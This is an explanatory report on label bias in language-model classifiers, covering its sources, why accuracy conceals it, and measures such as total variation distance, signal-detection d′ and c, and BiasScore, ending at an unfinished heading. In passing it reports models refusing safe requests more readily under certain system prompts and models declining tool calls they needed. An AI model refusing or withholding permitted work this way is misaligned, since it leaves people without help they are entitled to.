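# Label bias in language-model classifiers: why accuracy can hide it and how it is measured directly

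## What label bias is and how a language model classifies text

Label bias is a language model's tendency to favour certain categories when it classifies texts, regardless of what the texts contain. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. People now use such models to sort posts into hateful and harmless, reviews into positive and negative, and questions into topics. Social scientists use them as annotators, and Kotte (2026) points out in *Two Wrongs, No Right* that annotation in that field is mostly a step in measurement, such as finding what share of a set of tweets is hateful or whether that share has risen. A model that favours one label can shift all such figures.

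### From a prompt to a label

An ordinary classifier learns one task by adjusting its parameters on labelled examples. With a prompted language model, the user sets the task in a prompt and the parameters stay the same. The prompt can contain instructions, such as a sentence explaining which tweets count as hateful, and demonstrations, which are solved examples of the task. It ends with the text to classify and then a cue, often just the word "Label:". Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it has no demonstrations and few-shot if it has a handful.

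Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a small case. Their prompt shows the review "Subpar acting" with the sentiment Negative, then "Beautiful film" with the sentiment Positive, then "Amazing" with the sentiment left blank. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they used, assigns a probability to each of roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The classification needs only two of these numbers, the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative". Zhao and colleagues rescale the two so that they add up to one, and the larger decides the answer. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, write the general rule as

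$$\arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x, C)$$

where x is the text, C is the rest of the prompt (instructions and demonstrations), and Y is the set of allowed labels. In words: compute the probability of each allowed label as a continuation of the prompt, and return the label with the highest one.

Models treat "Yes" with a space before it and "Yes" without one as different tokens, so Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, add the two probabilities before comparing them with those for "No". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) note in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that many commercial models do not provide full probabilities. Some services show them only for the 20 most likely tokens. An experimenter who can't see the probabilities has to let the model write its answer and search that answer for one of the allowed labels. Some measures of label bias therefore start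 from probabilities, while others need only the labels.

The rule also ignores how far apart the probabilities are. A tweet with a probability of 0.51 on "hate" gets the same label as one with 0.99, so a small constant bias toward one label can decide the label of every text near the middle. With one of the sentiment prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried, GPT-3 put so much probability on Positive that many negative reviews scored above 0.5. The probabilities still separated most positive reviews from negative ones, but around 0.68 instead of 0.5, and 94% of the answers were correct when the researchers moved the cut-off there.

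### A preference without evidence

Reif and Schwartz define label bias as a model's tendency to assign more probability to certain answers regardless of the input. A model that labels 80% of reviews positive isn't necessarily biased, because 80% of the reviews may be positive. To isolate label bias, one needs a content-free input, such as a placeholder or random words, that gives no reason to choose either label. Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with the string "N/A". GPT-3 should have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but it put 61.8% on Positive.

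*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger tilt in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model released in 2021. The task came from TweetEval, a collection of tweet-classification tasks (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), and was to label each tweet "hate" or "neutral" according to whether it was hateful towards immigrants or women. Instead of tweets, Fei and colleagues gave the model strings of random words about as long as the average tweet in the set. GPT-J showed no preference for either label when the strings were made of random English words, but when the words were drawn at random from the tweets themselves, it assigned a probability of 0.95 to "hate" and 0.05 to "neutral".

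Words sampled from a hate-speech dataset are only weak evidence of hate, because they come from hateful and harmless tweets alike and have lost the grammar that would tell the two apart. In the 500 test tweets that Kotte sampled from the same task, 43% have "hateful" as their gold label, meaning the label taken as correct. Randomly sampled words from such tweets don't justify a figure of 95%. The bias also appeared on real tweets, most of which GPT-J labelled "hate" whichever demonstrations the prompt contained. The same model showed no such bias on a set of film reviews.

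GPT-J is an old model, but newer ones also show label bias. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models with downloadable weights from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. One task was to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither, with equal numbers of each. The models answered in digits, and most were heavily biased towards 1, the code for entailment. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 never answered 2, the code for contradiction. This design cannot distinguish a bias towards entailment from a bias towards the digit 1. Larger models, and models with extra training in following instructions, usually spread their answers more evenly.

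### Where the preference comes from

Three things enter the formula above: the label name, the prompt and the text. Fei and colleagues sort the sources of label bias accordingly.

Label names are words, and some appear more often than others in a model's training text. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3 to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics of equal size, and it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 names, a name's frequency on the web had a moderate correlation (0.67) with how often GPT-3 predicted it, so more than half of the variation in the predictions was due to other causes.

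The prompt adds its own bias, mostly through the demonstrations. Models tend to repeat the label that occurs most often among them and the label that occurs last. The second tendency can outweigh the first. When Zhao and colleagues showed a small version of GPT-3 three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set Negative.

The subject matter of the texts is another source of label bias, and it produced the 0.95 for GPT-J. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that decides from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. Medical language mostly concerns people who are ill, so its ordinary vocabulary makes the model more likely to answer "sick", even when a note reports that the patient is healthy. Among the 24 datasets they examined, this effect was strongest in detection tasks such as finding hate speech or irony.

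These sources can't be fully separated. When Fei and colleagues renamed the two hate-speech labels "X" and "Y", the subject matter no longer biased the model toward one label, since tweets about immigrants aren't associated with either letter. But the model also could no longer use the meanings of the label names to classify the tweets. After the researchers corrected for the bias, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best classifications of any pair they tried.

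Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add a fourth source, the length of the label. A label such as "very positive" consists of two tokens, and its probability is the probability of "very" multiplied by the probability of "positive" given that "very" came before. Each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one, which puts longer labels at a disadvantage. In their example, Llama 3.1 classifies a sentence from a customer who says a product has "completely changed" their life. The correct label, "very positive", receives a probability of 0.13, while "positive" receives 0.86.

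The obvious fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length no longer counts. But later tokens are often easy to guess from earlier ones, so averaging can favor longer labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed this by adding an irrelevant label, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, to a sentiment task. Each word of the passage is nearly certain given the words before it, and after averaging, the passage was rated the most likely sentiment, at 0.41. The same effect favored the label "Business & Finance" in a real set of question topics.

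### Four things that are easily taken for label bias

Label bias concerns the names of categories, whereas social prejudice means treating people differently according to the group they belong to. Kotte distinguishes the two by asking in which direction a model errs. Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, wrongly flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets in the hate-speech sample and missed only 5.1% of the hateful ones. This is a strong lean towards one label, but it doesn't show whether the false alarms fall more heavily on tweets about women than on tweets about immigrants. The two problems can overlap when the mention of a group causes the label bias. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reports that some models misread benign statements as hate speech because sensitive groups and topics appear in them.

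Part of the fairness literature uses "label bias" to mean errors in the gold labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, the bias is in the image annotations, and the task is to find the wrong ones. In this report, the term describes the model, which can be label-biased even on a dataset with no annotation errors. Wrong gold labels still distort most measures, because these compare the model's answers with the gold labels and so count annotators' mistakes as the model's.

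Confidence is the hardest of the four to distinguish from label bias, because "calibration" is used for both. Statisticians call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 0.8. Zhao and colleagues use "calibrating" to mean correcting a lean towards certain labels, and they explicitly distinguish the two meanings. If 60% of a set of reviews are positive and a model assigns 0.6 to Positive for every review, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but it gives every review the same label regardless of the text.

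That leaves unequal class sizes, which belong to the data and can hide a model's lean towards one label. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash infer the learning preferences of 153 students from their conversations with a chatbot. The gold labels came from a questionnaire, which on one dimension classed 114 students as "Sensing" and 39 as "Intuitive", so always answering "Sensing" would be right 74.5% of the time. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o labelled 124 students "Sensing", which is close to the questionnaire's 114, but it recognised only 11 of the 39 Intuitive students.

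Another dimension was more evenly split, with 80 "Active" students and 73 "Reflective" ones. GPT-4o leaned strongly towards Reflective and Gemini strongly towards Active. Both models classified the same conversations, so the class sizes can't account for the difference.

### Reading a confusion matrix

GPT-4o's answers on this dimension fit into a small confusion matrix, a table that counts how often items with each gold label received each predicted label.

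| Gold label | Predicted Active | Predicted Reflective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 23 | 57 | 80 |
| Reflective | 8 | 65 | 73 |
| Total | 31 | 122 | 153 |

The correct answers are on the diagonal, 23 and 65, which add up to 88 out of 153, an overall accuracy of 58%. Class-wise accuracy, also known as recall, is calculated separately for each row. It is the share of examples with a given gold label that the model labels correctly. It is 23 out of 80 (28.8%) for Active students and 65 out of 73 (89.0%) for Reflective students. Gemini shows the opposite pattern, with 97.5% for Active and 4.1% for Reflective. Zamanifard and colleagues conclude that short conversations contain no robust cues for this dimension. This may explain why the gaps are so wide, since a model with little evidence in the text gives its default label in most cases.

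The bottom row of the table shows something different, how often the model used each label. GPT-4o answered Active for 20.3% of the students, when 52.3% of them were Active. Total variation distance (TVD) turns such a mismatch into one number. For two distributions P and Q over the same labels, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in Y} \left| P(y) - Q(y) \right|$$

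The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no label in common. For GPT-4o, the predicted and true shares differ by 0.32 on both Active and Reflective, so half of the sum is also 0.32. This means that 32% of the predictions, 49 of the 153, would have to change for the totals to match. Gemini, which answered Active for 148 students, has a TVD of 0.44. The formula also works on probabilities, and Fei and colleagues use it to compare a model's label probabilities on random English words with those on random words from the dataset.

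A classifier can mislabel texts even when the TVD between its predicted and true shares is 0. Zephyr, another of the seven-billion-parameter models in Kotte's study, labelled exactly 43.0% of the 500 tweets hateful, which is the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. Each error affected about 68 tweets, so the two cancelled out in the overall share.

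## Why accuracy cannot show how biased a classifier is

Accuracy, like Zephyr's overall share of hateful tweets, doesn't show how the errors are distributed. It counts correct answers regardless of class, so a strongly biased classifier and an unbiased one can have the same accuracy. Reif and Schwartz point out that most work on label bias in language models still judged it indirectly, for instance by checking whether a correction improved accuracy or a similar score.

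### The argument

Accuracy is the average of the class-wise accuracies, weighted by class size:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k} w_k \, r_k$$

where w_k is the share of examples with gold label k, and r_k is the recall for that label. For GPT-4o and the Active and Reflective students, this is 0.523 × 0.288 + 0.477 × 0.890, or the 58% calculated from the confusion matrix.

Label bias moves errors between classes. Suppose a model becomes more biased towards Positive and gives this label to some reviews that it previously labelled Negative. This corrects its errors on the positive reviews among them and creates new errors on the negative ones. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of errors corrected and the number created, so accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same as the bias grows.

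Classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in how biased they are. For example, two classifiers might each label 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The even classifier labels 75 of each correctly, a recall of 0.75 for both classes. The lopsided classifier labels all the positive reviews but only 50 of the negative ones correctly, so its recalls are 1.00 and 0.50. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but the even classifier labels half of the reviews positive and the lopsided one labels three quarters of them positive. When the two classes are the same size, the gap between the recalls can be anywhere from 0 to 0.50 at 75% accuracy, and as wide as 0.80 at 60%.

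Accuracy can also rise while the gap between the recalls widens. If recall rises from 0.60 to 0.95 on positive reviews and from 0.50 to 0.55 on negative ones, accuracy rises from 55% to 75% and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.40. The new classifier is better on both classes, but 45 of its 50 errors are now negative reviews labelled Positive. Estimating the share of negative reviews from its labels would give 30%, whereas the less accurate classifier would give 45%, closer to the true 50%.

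In the opposite case, a correction removes the bias but leaves accuracy unchanged. If recalls of 0.90 and 0.60 both become 0.75, the model gets 15 fewer positive reviews right and 15 more negative ones, so accuracy doesn't show that the correction had any effect. Bhatt and Ivanova argue that such a correction is still worth applying when evaluating a model. If accuracy doesn't improve once the bias is gone, label bias wasn't limiting it, and the evaluator can look for other causes of the model's errors.

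Reif and Schwartz note that even a gain in accuracy after a correction doesn't show how much bias there was or how much is left. Suppose two corrections each raise accuracy from 70% to 75%. The first changes the recalls from 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.75, which removes a gap of 0.40. The second changes them from 1.00 and 0.40 to 0.95 and 0.55, which only narrows the gap from 0.60 to 0.40. In practice, one correction that Bhatt and Ivanova tested raised a Llama model's accuracy on an entailment task by 8.7 points while the TVD of its answers stayed at 0.33.

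These examples use the gap between recalls as a stand-in for label bias. With two equal classes, the gap is exactly twice the TVD between the predicted and gold label shares, so unequal recalls always mean the classifier overuses one label. With more classes, recalls can differ even when the classifier overuses no label, because some classes can be harder to recognise than others.

### How far high accuracy limits bias

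It is partly true that a model with very high accuracy makes too few errors for a strong bias to show. Two limits make this precise.

The TVD between predicted and gold label shares can't exceed the error rate. If we replace the gold labels with the model's predictions one at a time, the TVD starts at 0, and correct predictions don't change it. An error moves one example from one label to another, so with N examples, two shares change by 1/N each. The TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, so each error can raise it by at most 1/N. The final TVD is therefore at most the number of errors divided by N, which is the error rate. A model with 98% accuracy, for example, has a TVD of at most 0.02.

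The TVD reaches this limit when no two errors offset each other. Of GPT-4o's 65 errors on the Active and Reflective students, eight offset eight others, and the remaining 49 produce its TVD of 0.32. Zephyr's errors all offset each other. Researchers who compare maps divide errors in a similar way. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026), a study of flood and landslide risk, divides the disagreement between two maps into a part due to differences in class proportions and a part due to differences in class locations.

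The other limit concerns the class with the lowest recall. With K classes of equal size, accuracy is the plain average of the K recalls. The lowest recall is smallest when all the others are perfect, in which case the K recalls add up to the lowest one plus K − 1. They also add up to K times the accuracy, so

$$r_{\min} \;\geq\; 1 - K\,(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

At 95% accuracy, the lowest recall is at least 0.90 with two classes and at least 0.80 with four. With 14 classes, as in the encyclopedia task that Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3, it can be as low as 0.30. With 20 classes it can be zero, as it can whenever the error rate is at least 1/K. At 75% accuracy with two classes, the lowest recall can be 0.50, as it is for the lopsided classifier.

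High accuracy guarantees less about recall on small classes than on large ones. If a class makes up a share w of the data and every error falls on it, its recall is 1 − (1 − accuracy)/w. For a class with 5% of the examples, 95% accuracy therefore guarantees nothing about recall. If the other 95% all belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class reaches 95% accuracy with zero recall on the small one. The TVD between its predicted label shares and the true shares is only 0.05, so the label shares also look nearly right.

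High accuracy is therefore good evidence against a large bias when there are few classes of similar size, but weak evidence when there are many classes or the class that matters is rare. In either case, it is evidence only about the labels the model gave on the test texts. A strong preference for one label can rarely change a model's answers on easy texts but make it much less accurate on harder ones.

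### Other summary scores

Several common scores are meant to treat classes more fairly than accuracy does. Their values for the two classifiers from the review example are as follows.

| Score | Even (recalls 0.75, 0.75) | Lopsided (recalls 1.00, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Macro-F1, average of the class F1 scores | 0.750 | 0.733 |
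| Macro-F1, from average precision and recall | 0.750 | 0.789 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| Lower of the two recalls | 0.750 | 0.500 |

Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is the unweighted average of the recalls for each class. It solves the problem of unequal class sizes, so the classifier that always names the 95% majority scores only 50%, no better than guessing. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) shows the same advantage with a simulated model that answers a fixed share of the examples correctly and guesses the rest in proportion to class size. If that share is half, its accuracy is 75% with two equal classes and 95% when one class has 95% of the examples, while its balanced accuracy is 75% both times. But Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy is the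 accuracy one would get after rescaling all classes to equal size. When the classes are already equal, the two scores are identical, and neither distinguishes the even classifier from the lopsided one.

Opitz gives an example from a 2017 competition in classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One system had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes, and another had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. The gap between highest and lowest recall was 36.4 points for the first system and 5.8 for the second, but their accuracies differed by only 0.6 points (65.8% and 66.4%). The organisers ranked systems by balanced accuracy, which put the first system joint first (68.1%) and the second fifth (66.9%).

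Macro-F1 also accounts for precision, the share of texts given a label that belong to it. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all labels. The lopsided classifier labels 150 reviews positive and is right about 100 of them, so its precision for Positive is 0.667. Its recall is 1.00, which gives an F1 of 0.80. For Negative, its precision is 1.00, its recall 0.50 and its F1 0.667. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.733, compared with 0.750 for the even classifier. A reader who saw only these two scores would be unlikely to suspect that one classifier mislabels half of the negative reviews.

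Some researchers instead calculate macro-F1 by averaging the precisions and the recalls first and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, which raises the lopsided classifier's score to 0.789. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that this version is never lower than the usual one and can be up to 0.5 higher, with the largest differences for heavily biased classifiers. In one of their examples, adding a bias towards one class raises this version from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the usual one from 0.49 to 0.48. Fewer than a quarter of the 42 competition reports that Opitz checked gave a formula for their score, so readers often can't tell which version they are looking at.

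Cohen's kappa measures how far accuracy exceeds the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs and how often the model predicts it. In the review example, chance agreement is 50% for both classifiers, so they have the same kappa. The Matthews coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and gold labels, is higher for the lopsided classifier. This is consistent with Opitz's finding that the coefficient's formula gives higher scores to classifiers that use labels unevenly.

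Taking the lower of the two recalls does show the difference. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) scores yes–no answers this way because the average can be high when a model is nearly always right on one answer and nearly always wrong on the other. But the minimum still depends on both bias and ability. A classifier that guesses at random has a recall of 0.50 on each label, so it gets the same score as the lopsided classifier.

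The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve also does not detect label bias, but for a different reason. The curve plots the share of positive reviews that the model labels Positive against the share of negative reviews that it labels Positive, at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on how the model ranks the reviews. If two positive reviews score 0.95 and 0.80 and two negative ones score 0.65 and 0.60, the area is 1, the best possible value. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model labels all four Positive and gets half of them wrong. Shifting every review's log-odds by the same amount towards one label does not change the ranking, so it does not change the area.

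*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a large bias of this kind. Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 16% of the AI messages with each of the five prompts. Its confidence ratings still ranked the messages with an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, so the model could partly tell them apart even though it answered "human" nearly every time.

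### Separating discrimination from response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study human perception, measures separately how well a classifier tells two classes apart and how much it favours one of them. In the theory's simplest form, each text supplies some evidence for one label, say "hateful", and the classifier gives that label when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for hateful texts and another, equally wide, for harmless ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Response bias is measured by the criterion c, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

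Both follow from two shares. H is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier labels hateful, and F is the share of harmless tweets that it labels hateful:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The value c is negative when the classifier leans towards "hateful" and positive when it leans away from it.

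Mistral and Zephyr, the two models from Kotte's hate-speech sample, had accuracies of 63% and 73%. Mistral's H of 0.949 and F of 0.604 correspond to z values of 1.63 and 0.26, so its d′ is 1.37 and its c is −0.95. Zephyr's H of 0.684 and F of 0.239 give a d′ of 1.19 and a c of 0.12. By d′, Mistral separates the tweets at least as well as Zephyr does (with 500 tweets, the difference of 0.18 could be chance), and its low accuracy comes from its threshold. The theory predicts that Mistral's accuracy would be about 75% with the threshold at the midpoint.

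In the earlier example, the correction removed the bias without raising accuracy. By the same calculation, d′ fell from 1.53 (recalls of 0.90 and 0.60) to 1.35 (recalls of 0.75 and 0.75). If the correction had only moved the threshold, both recalls would have been 0.78. In this model, then, a correction that removes the bias without raising accuracy also reduces the classifier's discrimination.

The theory also shows how accuracy can hide a preference for one class on easy texts. When c is −1 and d′ is 5, recall is above 0.99 for the favoured class and 0.93 for the other, and accuracy is 97% if the classes are equal in size. On harder texts, where d′ is 1, the same c gives recalls of 0.93 and 0.31.

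When the classes are unequal in size, tuning a classifier for accuracy can make it strongly biased toward the larger class. If one class has 95% of the examples and d′ is 1, a threshold at the midpoint gives a recall of 0.69 on both classes and an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy is highest, at 95%, when c is 2.94, but the classifier then recognises fewer than one in a hundred members of the smaller class.

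### Signal detection theory applied to language models

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models decide whether to call an external tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) but opposite biases. The Gemma model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models were about equally good at distinguishing examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, but correcting their biases would mean making Gemma call the tool more often and Phi less often.

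Dong and colleagues also trained four models to act more readily, which did not significantly change their sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reworded yes–no questions to invite agreement or disagreement. The models mostly shifted towards "no", and the effect on accuracy again depended largely on which errors had been most common with the neutral wording. A shift towards one answer can therefore raise accuracy just by offsetting an existing bias towards the other.

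The same analysis applies to refusals if refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models using system prompts with different priorities. After accounting for the model and for how clearly the prompt was written, the type of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in response bias (c) but only 8% of that in discriminability (d′). All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt told them to prioritise refusing than when it told them to prioritise answering. The result rests mainly on the ten open models, which were tested on 850 requests each, because the three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 each. A rise in correct refusals after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better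 at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

A negative d′ points to a problem other than label bias. When Laubrock asked open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the models often ranked the texts in the wrong order, giving more support to "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. As Laubrock points out, a bias towards "human" moves the threshold equally for all texts and can't reverse their order. Removing label bias would therefore not correct the ranking.

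The criterion does not show why a model favors one answer. A model may answer "No" because it requires strong evidence before recommending an action, or because it is biased toward the word "No". Dong and colleagues separated the two by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a bias toward the word. The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers accounted for this bias.

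The assumption of equally wide bell curves is a more serious problem. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested it on three models by comparing the probabilities they gave to their correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. The spread was unequal in all 42 conditions, with ratios mostly between about 0.5 and 0.85. If the ratio is 0.6 and a model's F drops from 0.5 to 0.1 because its threshold moves, the d′ from the simple formula can rise from 1.0 to 1.5 although the evidence hasn't changed. Cacioli used a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread, but estimating the spread requires results at several thresholds. A single confusion matrix gives results at only one threshold, so the comparison of Mistral and Zephyr depends on an assumption that we can't test from their error rates alone.

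A recall of exactly 1.00 is also a problem, because its z value is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a log-linear correction for such cases, adding half an example to each count of hits or false alarms and one to each class total. With this correction, the lopsided classifier's d′ rises from 2.58 with 100 reviews per class to 3.29 with 1,000, although its recalls are the same. Also, d′ and c describe one threshold between two classes, so they don't extend directly to a task such as sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, where a model can favour several labels at once.

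## Measures based on label probabilities

A model's label probabilities show how strongly it leans towards each label, even when the lean changes none of its answers. Unlike d′ and c, they work for any number of labels. The simplest measure is the TVD between an even split and the model's probabilities on one content-free input. GPT-3 assigns Positive a probability of 61.8% on the review "N/A", which gives a TVD of 0.118.

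This measure can be unreliable because the placeholder can itself suggest a label. When Fei and colleagues used "N/A" to correct GPT-J's probabilities on three sentiment datasets, the model became slightly more biased towards the positive class, and longer strings of "N/A" increased this bias. The same number of random English words did not have this effect.

### The distance between two kinds of random words

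Fei and colleagues' own measure is the TVD between the model's label probabilities on random English words and on random words from the dataset:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in Y} \left| P(y \mid x_{\text{Eng.}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{i.d.}}) \right|$$

Here x_Eng. is the text of English words, and x_i.d. (for "in-domain") is the text of words from the dataset. On the hate-speech task, GPT-J splits its probability evenly between the labels for the English words but gives "hate" 0.95 for the dataset's words, so the distance is 0.45.

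The label names and the rest of the prompt are the same in both cases, so any bias they cause largely cancels out. A model that put 0.95 on "hate" for both texts would score 0, even though it is strongly biased. The formula therefore measures only the bias that comes from the subject matter, as Fei and colleagues intended. Reif and Schwartz later described it as a measure of a model's label bias in general, which is too broad.

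The distance needs no gold labels, so researchers can calculate it before annotating the data. It reflects the dataset as much as the model. Fei and colleagues calculated it for five models on 24 datasets, and the models largely agreed on which datasets had the largest distances. Entailment tasks had the smallest distances. Among sentiment tasks, film reviews had small distances, while financial statements and poems, which are rarer kinds of text, had much larger ones. GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing on the datasets with large distances.

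The distance can't be used to measure how much bias remains after Fei and colleagues' own correction, which divides each label's probability by the model's average probability for that label on random words from the dataset. For GPT-J, this means dividing by 0.95 for "hate" and by 0.05 for "neutral". On the dataset's random words, both results are 1, so the corrected model splits evenly between the labels, however biased it is on real tweets. On random English words, the same division turns an even split into 0.05 for "hate" and 0.95 for "neutral". The distance between these two splits is still 0.45, although the correction made GPT-J's labels on real tweets much more balanced. Comparing the corrected probabilities on the dataset's random words with an even split wouldn't help either, because the distance would always be 0.

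### How BiasScore works

Reif and Schwartz wanted a measure that works both before and after a correction, so for each task they held out 32 real examples with gold labels and used them only to measure bias.

Real texts contain evidence for their labels, which random words mostly don't. If most of the 32 examples are "yes" items, even a good model will put more probability on "yes" on average. Reif and Schwartz remove this effect by averaging in two stages. They first average the model's probabilities separately over the examples with each gold label ℓ:

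$$\hat{p}_{\ell}(y) = \frac{1}{n_\ell} \sum_{x \,:\, \text{gold}(x) = \ell} p(y \mid x, C)$$

where n with the subscript ℓ is the number of such examples. They then average these averages, giving each gold label the same weight, and calculate the TVD between the result and the uniform distribution:

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{\ell \in Y} \hat{p}_{\ell}(y), \qquad \text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in Y} \left| \hat{p}(y) - \frac{1}{|Y|} \right|$$

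Suppose a model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.80 on "yes" items and 0.40 on "no" items. These two values average 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for "no". Both differ from 0.50 by 0.10, so the BiasScore is 0.10. If 24 of the 32 examples were "yes" items and 8 were "no" items, a plain average over all of them would be 0.70 for "yes", and the TVD would be 0.20, half of it due to the uneven mix of examples.

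With two labels, BiasScore is half the difference between the model's average probability for the correct label on "yes" items (0.80 in the example) and on "no" items (0.60). It therefore doesn't depend on how good the model is. A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 1 scores 0, and so does one that always gives each label a probability of 0.50. The highest possible score is 0.50 with two labels and 0.75 with four, so scores from tasks with different numbers of labels aren't directly comparable.

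### Small scores with large effects, and the reverse

BiasScore averages probabilities, but the model's answer depends only on which label has the highest probability. In the following cases, all items with the same gold label get the same probability, and each gold label has the same number of items.

| p(yes) on "yes" items | p(yes) on "no" items | BiasScore | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | none |
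| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | every "no" item |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.22 | none |

The first two models have the same BiasScore, but one makes no errors and the other labels everything "yes". Reif and Schwartz acknowledge that a slight bias in the probabilities can change the answers dramatically if it always favours the same label. They therefore report BiasScore alongside RSD, a measure based on accuracy within each class.

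Bhatt and Ivanova describe the TVD in their experiments as a simplified version of this method, but they calculate it from the labels the model chose rather than from its probabilities. Calculated their way, the model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 has a TVD of 0.50, ten times its BiasScore.

The last model in the table is harder to judge because it has the highest BiasScore but makes no errors. Reif and Schwartz would call this a hidden bias. They suggest that such a bias could lead to unequal accuracy on more difficult items, but they do not report this as a result.

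As with the criterion c, a constant lean can be harmless on easy items and cause errors on harder ones. The log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of p(yes)/p(no), are 0 at the cut-off. For this model, they are 4.6 on "yes" items and −0.2 on "no" items. The midpoint is 2.2, a strong lean toward "yes". If harder items contained half as much evidence and the lean stayed the same, the log-odds would be 3.4 on "yes" items and 1.0 on "no" items. The corresponding probabilities of "yes" are 0.97 and 0.73, so the model would label every "no" item "yes".

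But the score could also be high because "yes" items contain much stronger evidence, even if the model doesn't lean towards either label. A hateful tweet may contain a slur, for example, while a harmless one contains nothing equally clear. With half the evidence, the log-odds in this situation would be 2.3 for "yes" items and −0.1 for "no" items, and the model would still make no errors. BiasScore is the same in both situations. A content-free input could help to distinguish them, because the model should put about 0.90 on "yes" in the first situation and about 0.50 in the second.

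In either case, the model's probabilities for "yes" are too high. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, its average probability for a label equals the share of items with that label. Here, half of the items are "yes" items, but the model's average probability for "yes" is 0.72. Estimating the share of "yes" items by averaging the probabilities would give 72%, while counting the model's labels would give the correct 50%.

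Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, use the log-odds as a measure of bias and call them separation. They tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and looked for cases in which a model wrote the same label for at least 80% of the texts. A separation above 3 or below −3, which corresponds to a probability of more than 0.95 for one label, was a good warning sign. Of the cases it flagged, 92.5% were of this kind, and it flagged 84.7% of all such cases. This threshold would miss the model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, whose separation is 0.2. Guo and Yuan also count how many texts have a separation above 0, which for this model would be all of them.

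### Is the uniform distribution the right ideal?

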